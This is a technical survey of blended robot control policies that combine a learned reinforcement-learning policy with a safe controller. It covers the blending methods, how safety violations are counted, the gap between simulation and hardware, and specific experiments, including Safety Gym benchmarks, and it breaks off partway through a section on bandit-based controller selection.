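# Measuring the safety of blended robot policies in simulation and on hardware

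## How learned and safe policies are combined, and how safety is counted

A blended robot policy is a controller that combines a learned policy, still improving through practice, with a trusted safe policy. The learned policy generates a command, the safe policy generates another or corrects the first, and the motors receive a single resulting command. Engineers use blends because a learning algorithm's first commands are close to random, and a real drone or robot arm that executes them may break before it can learn from them.

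The usual learning method is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. A policy maps what the robot observes, such as its position and speed, to an action, such as four rotor thrusts. After each action, the robot receives a reward, a number that rates the step. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until a time limit or a failure. A reset then puts the robot in a new starting state. The algorithm changes the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Learning is dangerous because the algorithm has to try actions with unpredictable consequences to find out which changes help.

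Most of this practice happens in a simulator, a program that computes the robot's next state from its current state and its action. OpenAI Gym is a programming interface with a collection of simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to landing a spacecraft. MuJoCo is a physics engine that computes the motion of jointed bodies and their contacts. Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a set of simulated navigation tasks that scores contact with hazards separately from the reward. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) reviewed the field's experiments and found that work encouraging safety in reinforcement learning relied mostly on simulation. The largest share of real-robot experiments was in work that certifies learned controllers, though most tests there were also simulated.

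### Averaging, switching and projecting

Write $u_L$ for the action of the learned policy, $u_S$ for the action of the safe policy and $u$ for what the robot executes. The simplest blend is a weighted average:

$$u = k\,u_S + (1-k)\,u_L, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1.$$

Zhang, Balkcom and Li (2019), in *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision*, start with $k$ close to 1, so that the safe policy dominates, and lower $k$ by a few percent whenever the blend reaches a target score. At $k=0$, only the learned policy is used.

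Other methods never remove the safe controller. In residual reinforcement learning, which *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning* (2024) classes as blending with a fixed weight, the safe controller supplies a base action and the learned policy adds a correction. Adaptive methods let $k$ vary with how capable the learned policy is. Some treat each policy's output as a probability distribution and combine the two by Bayes' rule. If both distributions are Gaussian, with variances $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_L^2$, the combined mean is again a weighted average, with $k = \sigma_L^2/(\sigma_S^2+\sigma_L^2)$, so the safe policy gets more weight where the learned one is more uncertain. *CHEQ-ing the Box* (2025) applied adaptive weighting to a physical polishing robot and trained directly on the hardware.

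Averaging the two policies' actions with weight $k$ on $u_S$ gives the same expected action as a random choice that executes $u_S$ with probability $k$ and $u_L$ otherwise, but the executed actions differ. An average is usually a command that neither policy proposed, and it can be unsafe even when both proposals were safe, as when one steers left of a post and the other right. A random choice always executes one of the two proposals, so the action varies around the mean with variance $k(1-k)(u_S-u_L)^2$. With $k=0.5$ and steering commands of $-20°$ and $+20°$, the average is a constant $0°$, while the random choice has a standard deviation of $20°$. Redrawing at every step makes the robot jerk between the two commands. Drawing once per episode gives smooth motion, but some episodes then run entirely on the learned policy.

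Switching replaces the coin with a test:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_L & \text{if the test accepts } (s, u_L)\\ u_S & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the current state. The test may concern the state alone. Given a model of the robot and a bound on disturbances, an engineer can compute a set of states from which the robot can always stay safe; the learned policy acts in the interior and the safe policy takes over at the boundary. Or the test may concern risk. A safety critic, a network trained to predict the probability of a future failure, assigns a value $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,u_L)$, and the blend accepts the action if that value is below a threshold $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon$ is a judgement: a low threshold hands nearly everything to the safe policy, and a high one lets failures through.

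Projection keeps as much of the learned action as the constraints permit:

$$u = \arg\min_{v \in A(s)} \|v - u_L\|^2,$$

where $A(s)$ is the set of allowed actions in state $s$. This is the usual form of a safety filter. If $u_L$ is already allowed, nothing changes. Otherwise the robot executes the nearest action that is. Much depends on how far ahead $A(s)$ looks. A filter that checks only the next time step can approve a command that breaks no rule now and leaves the robot moving too fast to stop. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used a predictive filter on a small quadrotor. In simulation it planned 20 steps ahead at 50 steps a second, and it had to find a trajectory that ended in a region where a hand-tuned backup controller could hold the drone. The safe policy is still there in such a design, hidden inside the definition of $A(s)$.

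Projection tends to leave the robot at the edge of the allowed set, because the nearest allowed action is usually on that edge. Switching can move the robot away from it. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated planar quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds each. Neither method allowed a violation, and switching to a randomly drawn safe action gave higher reward on average. They also cite an argument by Fisac and colleagues that, in uncertain real environments, steering directly away from danger works better than projection.

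All such guarantees depend on the model used in the test. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint: hard constraints, which hold at every step, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that training only encourages. A learned filter usually belongs at the weak end of this range. In *FAITH* (2026), for instance, the safety result holds for an ideal filter, but the deployed network only approximates that filter, so the result does not apply to the network.

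### What the numbers count

In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) include a wide range of problems under robot safety: physical harm, broken task order, states in which the robot should no longer act by itself, and hazardous instructions. They also warn against treating task success as evidence of safety. Experiments on blended policies mostly measure safety more narrowly, by counting violations of constraints that the experimenter wrote down beforehand.

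A violation need not involve contact with anything. In the simulated drone task of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the drone tracks a figure-eight, and the position limits lie 5% inside the extent of that figure. A drone that followed the path perfectly would break the limit on every lap. Their unfiltered baseline was in violation for 82.8% of its training steps. That number is meaningful for comparing controllers on the same task, and nearly meaningless as an estimate of how often a drone would hit a wall. (How bad each violation is physically is a separate measurement.)

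Return measures task performance and is a poor measure of safety, although researchers sometimes use it as one. In Gym's lunar lander task, Zhang and colleagues treat a return below 0 as a crash and a return above 200 as a successful landing. This works when the reward includes a large penalty for crashing. In the figure-eight task, the reward depends only on distance from the path, with a maximum of 1 per step and 250 per episode, so a policy can get a high return while constantly violating safety constraints.

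Failures are falls, crashes or shutdowns that end the trial. They are easier to interpret than violations and much rarer. Cumulative violations are the total over all of training. This depends on when training stops, so a fair comparison fixes either the number of steps or the level of performance reached.

The intervention rate is the share of time steps in which the safe policy or filter changed the learned action. A low rate is ambiguous, since a safe learned policy and a filter that misses hazards both produce one. The rate also ignores the size of the change, so a one-degree nudge and a full override each count once. It is nearly useless for averaging, because any $k$ above zero changes the action wherever the two policies disagree, so it is better to report $k$ itself. The definition also varies among provably safe methods. Krasowski and colleagues count altered steps for switching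 and projection, but they compare the volumes of allowed action sets for methods that restrict the available actions in advance, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

A violation rate needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator can reverse which controller ranks as safer. In an invented log, two walking controllers each run ten episodes of at most 20 seconds. Controller A runs at 50 control steps a second and always reaches the time limit. Controller B runs at 25 control steps a second. It reaches the time limit in four episodes and falls early in the other six, which last 20 seconds in total, so it walks for only 100 seconds across all ten.

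| Measure | A | B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time and steps | 200 s, 10,000 steps | 100 s, 2,500 steps | |
| Violating steps, total | 100 | 30 | B |
| Violating steps per episode | 10 | 3 | B |
| Violating steps per second | 0.50 | 0.30 | B |
| Share of steps in violation | 1.0% | 1.2% | A |
| Episodes with any violation | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | A |
| Falls | 0 | 6 | A |

B has fewer violations in total and per episode partly because it falls, and a robot on the ground stops adding violations to the log. It has fewer per second only because its slower control loop takes half as many samples of the same excursion. Measuring time instead of samples removes that advantage, since A spent 2 of its 200 seconds in violation (1%) and B spent 1.2 of its 100 (1.2%). A's violations also occurred in two episodes, so a count of separate events would look very different from a count of steps.

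Termination rules have the same effect in published work. In one cart-pole benchmark by Brunke and colleagues, any violation ended the episode, so no episode could contain more than one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let episodes continue after a violation because ending them early kept the unfiltered baseline from learning, so one episode could contain up to 250. Per-episode figures from the two setups cannot be compared.

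### Safety in training, safety in use, and who gets the credit

A controller that is safe to use can still be dangerous to train. In drone experiments, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues separated the two kinds of safety by training some policies with the safety filter and others without it, then testing every policy both with and without the filter. During filtered training, the filter corrected every action, each episode began in a state that the filter could certify, and the reward fell by $\alpha\|u_L-u\|^2$ for each correction. A larger $\alpha$ penalizes the learned policy more for relying on the filter.

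| Training | Training steps in violation | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 0.23% | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 0.22% | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 0.22% | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 0.22% | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on at test time, none of these controllers violated a constraint, but their shares of training steps in violation differed by a factor of more than 300. Reporting only deployment safety would hide this difference. The remaining violations, in 0.22% of training steps, occurred because the researchers had softened the constraints so that the filter's optimisation always had a solution.

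The last two columns compare returns with and without the filter, to show whether the score depends on the blend or the learned policy can achieve it alone. At $\alpha=0.1$ the blend performs well, but the learned policy fails on its own because it has come to depend on the corrections. At $\alpha=10$ the average return is the same with and without the filter, though the spread across runs is much wider without it (a standard deviation of 50 against 14). Every policy violated constraints once the filter was removed, even where the average return was unchanged. The gains in the column with the filter are modest relative to its spread of 13 to 17 points, so the study's result on training violations is stronger.

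Which score matters depends on what will run on the robot. Zhang and colleagues plan to remove the supervisor, so the learned policy's own score shows whether their method worked, and the blend's score describes the risk until then. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) instead deploys the policy with the same filter it trained under. Its central theorem is that such filtering need not lower the best performance a policy can reach within the constraints. For a permanent blend like this, the learned policy's score without the filter is useful mainly for predicting what happens if the filter fails or someone switches it off.

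Hardware adds another place to misread a table. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, five times with each controller. The return rose from 263.5 for the unpenalised baseline to 316.1 for the best filtered version. The violation percentages printed beside those returns, 47.7% for the baseline and between 2.7% and 11.9% for the filtered versions, come from training, and the training took place in a simulator. They are not counts of what happened in the air. (Five flights could not bound the rate of a rare failure in any case.)

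### What a reset hides, and where simulators go wrong

After a simulated crash, the next episode starts at once with an undamaged robot. On hardware, someone has to pick the robot up, inspect it, perhaps replace a propeller or a gearbox, and recalibrate. Even falls that break nothing wear the joints, so the robot that begins episode 500 is slightly different from the one that began episode 1. The return and the violation count include none of this work or wear. In the cart-pole benchmark, each learning method used more than nine hours of simulated time, with a reset after every violation. If violations were frequent, the same run on hardware would mean weeks of interruptions.

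Simulator resets also create starting states that no laboratory can reproduce. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of objects that appear at exact positions with preset velocities. The simulated drone began its test episodes from one hundred randomly generated states, while the real one began every flight hovering at the same point, one metre up. Simulators can also provide exact collision information that a real robot lacks, so a violation counter that relies on it needs a sensor-based substitute on hardware.

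The reality gap is the difference between the simulated system and the physical one. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish it from the performance gap, which for a policy $\pi$ is $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, where $J$ is the expected discounted return. The same formula can be used with a violation rate instead of the return, but a small gap in return doesn't guarantee a small gap in violation rate. For example, a walking robot may move almost as fast on a real floor as in simulation but slip far more often.

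Contact is among the largest sources of mismatch between simulation and hardware. Real surfaces deform, and friction changes with sliding speed as contacts alternate between sticking and slipping. Simulators use point contacts and simple springs instead to save computation, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip on the real robot. Actuators are another source. A typical simulated motor delivers the commanded torque instantly, but real motors lag, have play in their gears, and weaken as the battery voltage drops under load. An emergency correction requires a sudden, large torque, which a low battery may fail to deliver.

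Delay builds up in the motor electronics and in communication links, which can also lose packets. The safety filter then corrects a state that the robot has already left. At its speed limit of 2 metres a second, the Crazyflie travels 8 centimetres during a delay of one 40-millisecond control step. Sensing errors do similar harm. Many simulators add random noise of fixed size, but real sensor noise varies with motion, temperature and surface, and its errors persist from one reading to the next.

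A filter can allow for these errors by assuming a bound on the mismatch between its model and the robot. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured a largest mismatch of 0.0205 in their main simulation and 0.1267 for the hardware experiments, where the filter also used a simpler model and longer time steps. Because the hardware maximum came from outliers, they set the bound at 0.0515, the mean plus three standard deviations. Some recorded errors therefore exceeded the bound within which the filter's guarantee holds.

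Hardware can sometimes look safer than simulation, because laboratories often add virtual walls and automatic stops that the simulator lacks. These can prevent violations that the blended policy would otherwise have caused.

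## Averaging a supervisor with a learner in OpenAI Gym

In the 2019 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an existing controller, called the supervisor, hands control to a learned policy over a few hundred simulated episodes. The learning algorithm is old, but the experiments are still useful because they are small enough to check by hand and because later blends have the same problems with counting crashes and averaging commands.

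### Handing over control

The learner is DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains an actor network and a critic network together. The actor is the learned policy. The critic estimates $Q(s,u)$, the expected return after taking action $u$ in state $s$, and the slope of that estimate shows which way to change the action. The robot executes the weighted average of $u_S$ and $u_L$ plus exploration noise, which shrinks during training.

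Blending weakens the learning signal. Because $u_L$ enters the command with a factor of $1-k$, the chain rule multiplies the actor's gradient by the same factor, so at $k=0.94$ the actor receives 6% of the usual signal. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second term that pulls the actor toward the supervisor. For actor parameters $\theta$, the update follows the direction

$$(1-k)\,\nabla_u Q\;\nabla_\theta u_L \;+\; k\,(u_S-u_L)\,\nabla_\theta u_L.$$

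The printed equations omit the last factor and leave the sign of the second term unclear. This version moves the actor toward the supervisor. Early in training the actor mostly imitates the supervisor, and later it mostly follows the critic. With a constant imitation weight, the actor could never become much better than its supervisor.

In the lunar lander experiments, the supervisor's weight $k$ fell by 6% every four episodes. After 300 episodes and 75 cuts, $k$ is $0.94^{75} \approx 0.0097$, which agrees with the reported supervisor share of under 1%. The weight drops below one half after 48 episodes and below one tenth after 152, so the learned policy supplies more than 90% of the command for about half of the run. The general algorithm lowers $k$ only after the blend reaches a target score, but this schedule, as described, depends only on the number of episodes, so supervision would keep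 falling even if the blend performed badly.

Each cut also changes the robot's behaviour at once. If the weight falls from $k$ to $k'$, the command in every state shifts by $(k-k')(u_L-u_S)$, which is large wherever the two policies disagree. To cancel the shift, the learned policy would have to switch at the same moment to

$$u_P = \frac{(k-k')\,u_S + (1-k)\,u_L}{1-k'}.$$

Zhang and colleagues train a second network, the pioneer, to approximate this. It starts as a copy of the actor and learns to output actions that, when averaged with the supervisor's at the next weight, $k'$, reproduce what the blend executed in high-return episodes. When the weight is cut to $k'$, the pioneer replaces the actor. Because $u_P$ is an average of $u_S$ and $u_L$, the learned network picks up a little of the supervisor's behavior each time. With no other training, it would end up as a copy of the initial blend,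 which was almost entirely supervisor.

Zhang and colleagues compared runs with and without the pioneer, using a supervisor whose average return was above 200. Without the pioneer, performance dropped sharply once $k$ fell below 0.47, after about 52 episodes, and then recovered over the rest of training. With the pioneer, the average return stayed above 200. Some crashes remained, and they suspect these come from the supervisor, which also crashes occasionally when it flies alone.

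Sudden jumps don't easily explain the timing of the drop. A 6% cut lowers the weight by 0.06 at the start and by less than 0.03 at $k=0.47$, so the largest jumps come first, when the learned policy is also at its worst. The drop comes later, just after the learned policy begins to supply the larger share of the command. The pioneer may help mainly because it imitates good episodes, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of smoothing.

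### Landings and crashes

The most informative safety result comes from a weak supervisor, which Zhang and colleagues stopped training after 1,000 episodes, when its average return was around 100. They counted outcomes over 300 episodes. The last column is the total minus crashes and successful landings.

| Controller | Crashed | Landed successfully | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor alone | 54 | 30 | 216 |
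| Blend during training | 23 | 37 | 240 |

The crash rate falls from 18% to under 8%. If the episodes were independent, that difference would be almost four standard errors, while the seven extra landings would be less than one standard error. Episodes in a training run aren't independent, though, and the paper gives no spread over repeated runs. The total also combines controllers ranging from nearly pure supervisor to nearly pure learner, and the paper doesn't show when the 23 crashes happened. Still, a blend that crashes less than its own supervisor while it is learning is a good result. By the end of the run, the blend's return was between 130 and 160 and rising slowly. DDPG without a supervisor had no successful landing in its first 340 episodes.

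The other three tasks run in the MuJoCo simulator.

| Task | Return that counts as solved | Supervisor | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, good supervisor | 950 | above 950 | 1,000 throughout |
| Inverted pendulum, weak supervisor | 950 | about 255 | slightly better than the supervisor |
| HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner | 4,800 | about 4,300 | reached 4,800 |
| Reacher, a two-joint arm | −3.75 | about −5 | similar to the supervisor |

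The gain is clearest in HalfCheetah because another 10,000 rounds of training had not improved its supervisor. In Reacher, the blend took 350 episodes to match a supervisor that had taken over 10,000 to train. Zhang and colleagues think that a supervisor too far from solving a task leads the learner through states that matter little, which would explain the weak pendulum result.

Only the pendulum task is relevant to safety. The simulator gives one point for each step the pole stays up, up to 1,000, so a return of 1,000 means the pole never fell. HalfCheetah and Reacher have no failure event. Their returns measure how well the blend ran or reached, minus a penalty for large motor commands, and don't record whether anything was hit or broken.

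### How the crashes were counted

Treating every lunar lander episode with a return below 0 as a crash can misclassify some episodes. Gym's reward gives credit for approaching the pad and subtracts 100 points for a crash, so a lander that flies most of the way and then crashes can finish above zero. Another can hover, burn fuel, drift from the pad and finish below zero without hitting anything. The simulator detects contact between the hull and the ground, so crashes could have been counted directly. The comparison between the two controllers still holds if the errors are similar for both, which they may be, but 23 and 54 are better read as counts of episodes with negative returns than as counts of crashes.

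A larger omission is that the crash totals exclude the supervisor's own training. Zhang and colleagues introduce their method for the case where a hand-designed controller already exists, but in the experiments they trained every supervisor from scratch with DDPG, for 1,000 or 1,500 episodes on the lander. Someone who followed the same steps on a physical drone would have had most of the crashes before the count began. A hand-designed supervisor would avoid these training crashes, but no experiment in the paper uses one. The paper leaves real robots to future work, so it has no evidence on damage.

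### When the average of two commands is safe

A set of actions is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. The average of two actions lies on that line, so if the safe actions form a convex set and both proposals are safe, every $k$ from 0 to 1 gives a safe command. Limits on motor force usually define a convex set. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) uses convexity to show that a blend of two commands within an aircraft's control limits stays within them.

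During training the learned action is often unsafe, and then the weight matters. Suppose that the rule is $u \le c$, that the supervisor obeys it and that the learned policy doesn't, so $u_S < c < u_L$. The blend obeys the rule when

$$k\,u_S+(1-k)\,u_L \le c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad k \ge \frac{u_L-c}{u_L-u_S}.$$

The numerator is how far the learned action exceeds the limit, and the denominator is the distance between the two proposed actions. With $c=1$, $u_S=-2$ and $u_L=3$, the smallest safe weight on the supervisor is $2/5 = 0.4$, which puts the blend exactly on the limit, since $0.4(-2)+0.6(3)=1$. A supervisor whose action is barely safe needs far more weight, about 0.95 when $u_S=0.9$. If there are several such limits, $k$ has to satisfy the strictest.

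A schedule like the lander's doesn't account for this. Its $k$ falls below 0.4 after 60 episodes, and from then on the blend exceeds the limit wherever the learned policy still outputs 3. To stay safe, the learned policy has to improve at least as fast as $k$ falls, with an output of at most 1.75 at $k=0.2$ and at most 1 at $k=0$. Exploration noise adds to the risk because Zhang and colleagues add it after averaging, so a larger $k$ doesn't reduce it, and a blend exactly at the limit exceeds it whenever the noise is positive. The argument also assumes a safe supervisor, but their weak one crashed in 18% of its episodes, so even $k=1$ would not have been safe.

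Obstacles break the convexity assumption, as in the example of the post. Suppose that the supervisor steers 20° left, the learned policy steers 20° right, and the robot misses the post if it steers at least 10° to either side. The blended angle is $20(1-2k)$ degrees, so the robot hits the post for any $k$ between 0.25 and 0.75. "The least safe weight" has no useful meaning here, because the unsafe weights lie between two safe ranges. If the two policies keep disagreeing, a gradual handover by averaging has to pass through the unsafe range. On the lander's schedule, $k$ would be in this range from episode 21 to episode 92.

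Research on shared control, where a person and an automatic controller steer together, described this problem before 2019. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) shows that the weighted average of two whole trajectories can be unsafe even when both are safe. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) argues for a rival method because this can happen even among stationary obstacles and it is hard to predict when. Linear blending is still among the most widely used methods in shared control, according to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which traces its failures in cluttered scenes to the same nonconvexity.

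The pioneer and the imitation term give Zhang and colleagues' method some protection because both keep the learned policy close to what the supervisor or the earlier blend did. A learner that starts with a left-steering supervisor will probably learn to steer left too. The protection weakens as $k$ falls and the critic gains influence. None of the four tasks contains an obstacle with two ways round it, so the experiments can't show how often this protection fails.

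Convex action limits are also not enough when the real constraint is on where the robot ends up. Van Wijk and colleagues illustrate this with a point moving along a line toward a wall. The main controller accelerates at full power ($u=+1$), and the backup brakes at full power ($u=-1$). Every average of the two is a legal command, but with equal weights they cancel, and the point coasts toward the wall without slowing. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists such cancellation among the reasons blends are hard to certify, along with unintended resting points that mixing the two controllers can create.

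The remedy is to let the weight depend on the state. For each state, van Wijk and colleagues simulate the backup controller forward and check that it could still stop safely. If the backup's weight reaches 1 at the edge of the set of states that pass this check, the blended controller can never leave the set. A hand-chosen weight function meets this condition and is provably safe in their model, but the point oscillates at the edge as the two controllers work against each other. They eliminate the oscillation by computing, at each moment, the smallest backup weight that keeps the constraints satisfied. They ran their tests in simulation, on the moving point and a fixed-wing aircraft.

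### Learning the weight

State-dependent weights can also be learned. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, RL-AR. Its safe policy is a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead with an approximate model, executes the first action and plans again. A small network outputs the weight $k(s)$. The weight starts at 0.999 or more in every state, and training moves it toward whatever value the critic rates highest. In rarely visited states, the weight has had few updates and should still be close to 1.

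The method was tested on four simulated systems: two versions of blood glucose control, a chemical reactor and a pole balanced on a cart. Only the last resembles a robot. In each, the controller's model was deliberately wrong. The cart's pole, for example, weighed three times what the model assumed. An episode ended in failure when the system's state left its safe bounds. The table gives the number of failures in the first 100 training episodes, averaged over five runs.

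| Controller | Glucose, insulin only | Glucose, two hormones | Reactor | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model predictive controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe controller plus learned correction | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Learner alone | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

The safe controller in the second row never failed by itself, so the blend's contribution was a higher return without added failures. Avoiding added failures takes some care, since the learned correction in the third row, which had no adjustable weight, did add them.

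Tian and colleagues also tested how inaccurate the model could be before the method failed. In the simpler glucose task, failures occurred only when two parameters of the simulated patient were three-eighths of their modelled values or lower. The safe controller caused all of these failures because it was planning with an inaccurate model. The weight on the safe controller then dropped quickly, and the learned policy ended the failures.

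Their theory guarantees less safety than the results in the table suggest. One theorem limits how far the blend's expected return can differ from the safe controller's. It assumes a finite number of states, and the limit grows with that number, so it is not useful for tasks with continuous states. The theorem also covers only return, and the rule that trains $k(s)$ does not require safe actions. Training accounts for danger only through the reward's penalty for failure. They report no hardware test.

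A newer method ties the weight directly to danger. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, compute a safety margin $m(s)$ that is 1 well inside a certified safe region and 0 at its edge. The safe policy is a simple feedback law that would keep the modelled robot inside the region. Its weight is

$$k(s) = \frac{e^{p(1-m(s))}-1}{e^{p}-1}.$$

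The safe policy has no influence at $m=1$ and full control at $m=0$, whatever the value of $p$. Training adjusts $p$ between 1 and 25, and a higher $p$ makes the handover later. With a tenth of the margin left, the safe policy's weight is 0.85 at $p=1$ and 0.08 at $p=25$.

A version of the least-weight formula that allows for random actions supports this shape. In the example above, if the learned action varies around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the blend is allowed to break the limit 5% of the time, the least weight rises from 0.40 to about 0.48. Averaging also multiplies the learned policy's randomness by $1-k$, so exploration fades near the edge, unlike the noise in the 2019 method. Because the spread of the learned actions is hard to estimate during training, the method uses the formula only as a guide to the shape of the curve.

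Smooth blending is also meant to help learning. When a switch replaces the learned action outright, the result no longer depends on what the learned policy proposed, so the policy gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention. Cao and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart-pole by moving the task's target up to 0.2 metres from the point the safe policy steers towards. With the smooth blend, the safe policy's weight kept falling over training. With switching and an off-centre target, the intervention rate stopped falling after about 20,000 steps and the critic's errors grew rapidly.

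In the paper's main comparison, the smooth blend had zero violations during training on all four simulated tasks: cart-pole, glucose control, a quadrotor flying to a goal and a four-legged robot crossing uneven ground. These results depend on the setting of an extra margin, which makes the safe policy take full control before the edge of the certified region. The margin is zero for cart-pole and glucose control and 0.5 for the quadrotor and four-legged robot. The paper's sensitivity test shows the margin's effect, averaged over five runs.

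| Task | Extra margin | Smooth blend: return | Violations | Switching: return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 0 | 498.0 | 1.0 | 142.9 | 53.6 |
| Quadrotor | 0.5 | 740.8 | 0 | 17.5 | 50.0 |
| Quadrotor | 0.75 | 693.8 | 0 | 22.7 | 0 |
| Quadruped | 0 | 3,484.7 | 1.0 | 1,558.6 | 1.4 |
| Quadruped | 0.5 | 2,015.2 | 0 | 1,880.5 | 0.2 |
| Quadruped | 0.75 | 1,479.2 | 0 | 1,969.6 | 0 |

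On the quadruped, the smooth blend's return fell 42% when its violations went from one to none. If each method uses the best margin at which it had no violations, their returns on the quadruped are nearly equal (2,015 against 1,970, with spreads of several hundred). On the quadrotor, the smooth blend performs much better than the other method at every margin in the table.

The comparison also includes a blend with a learned weight, for which they cite RL-AR. It had no violations on glucose control, an average of 960.6 on the quadruped and over 47,000 on the quadrotor. On cart-pole, where Tian and colleagues had counted no failures, it averaged 39.8 with a standard deviation of 89.0. Five whole-number counts can produce those two figures in only one way: 199 violations in one run and none in the other four. The bounds differ between the two studies, and so does the counting window. Tian and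 colleagues counted failures over 100 episodes, while Cao and colleagues trained for 200,000 steps, which is at least 400 episodes. They report that violations rose sharply as the safe policy's weight fell, and a short window could end before that happens. (They also ran the rival method themselves, and its inventors might have tuned it better.)

Cao and colleagues did train on a physical cart-pole. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, ran the blend 50 times a second while a remote workstation updated the networks. Over three runs, performance improved and the safe policy's weight declined. They describe the interaction as safe but don't report how many violations occurred, and they ran no other method on the same rig. Failures on a cart-pole are also usually minor, such as the pole falling or the cart reaching the end of its rail. There is no hardware test of their quadrotor or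 quadruped, where a failure would be a crash or a fall.

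## Blended and filtered controllers in Safety Gym

Zhang, Tian, Cao and their colleagues each defined failure or violation for their own tasks, so their counts are hard to compare. Safety Gym provides shared tasks and a shared way of counting violations. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In its 18 tasks, a simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box without touching certain objects or entering certain areas.

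### What a unit of cost measures

After each action the simulator returns a reward $r_t$ for progress on the task and, separately, a cost $c_t$. By default the cost is 1 if the robot did anything forbidden in that step and 0 otherwise. The learner's problem is

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le 25,$$

where an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues keep the two signals apart because a single reward with a built-in penalty forces the designer to guess the penalty's size. If it is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing.

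The limit of 25 allows violations in 2.5% of steps on average. A policy meets it exactly if it has 39 episodes with no violations and one in which all 1,000 steps are violations. Ray and colleagues measure safety during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the total number of steps. A training run whose average cost equals the limit has a cost rate of 0.025, or 250,000 unsafe steps over the 10 million that they gave each wheeled or sliding robot.

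A unit of cost is one time step with at least one forbidden interaction. The equivalent interaction on a real floor would depend on the object.

| Object | What adds cost | Physical contact |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Entering a circle marked on the ground | None |
| Vase | Touching or moving a small block | Yes |
| Pillar | Touching a fixed post | Yes |
| Gremlin | Touching a moving object | Yes |
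| Button | Pressing the wrong one | Yes, as in normal use |

The count doesn't depend on speed or force. A robot that rolls slowly through a circle for 50 steps accumulates a cost of 50, while one that hits a pillar at full speed and bounces off within a step accumulates a cost of 1. Zero cost doesn't always mean zero collisions, because the easier version of the Goal task contains a vase that the robot can hit without adding to the cost, and the easier version of the Push task contains a pillar of the same kind. Ray and colleagues describe the tasks as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them.

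*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor suite, adds robots, tasks and constraints. It includes running robots whose cost depends on their speed, and a robotic hand that incurs cost when one finger joint leaves the range from −10° to 10°, although the joint can move twice as far. A simulated two-legged runner trained without constraints averaged a cost of 933 per episode just by running too fast. Ji, Zhang and colleagues warn that results may not transfer well to complex real applications.

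Ray and colleagues' first results show how much the constraint reduces return. PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms that ignore cost. Their Lagrangian versions subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and raise that multiple while the cost is above the limit. CPO (constrained policy optimization) solves a small constrained problem at every update. The figures are averages over all 18 tasks, relative to plain PPO.

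| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The Lagrangian versions nearly meet the limit by the end of training, but lose between two-thirds and three-quarters of the return. They still incur about a quarter of PPO's cost during training. These algorithms learn about danger only by encountering it, which is the reason for adding a second controller.

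### Choosing between two controllers with a bandit

An early attempt to achieve high return with few safety violations trained two controllers separately and switched between them. *Blending Controllers via Multi-Objective Bandits* (Gohari, Djeumou and colleagues, 2020) treats the choice of controller as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and learns from the payouts. The controllers are the machines, and each payout has a reward part and a safety part. The algorithm doesn't need a model of the robot.

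For each controller $x$ and each objective $i$, the algorithm predicts the next step's payout from a vector of features $\psi$, which comes from the controllers' own neural networks. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\hat\mu_x^i = \hat\theta_i\cdot\psi_x + \beta\,\|\psi_x\|_{V^{-1}}.$$

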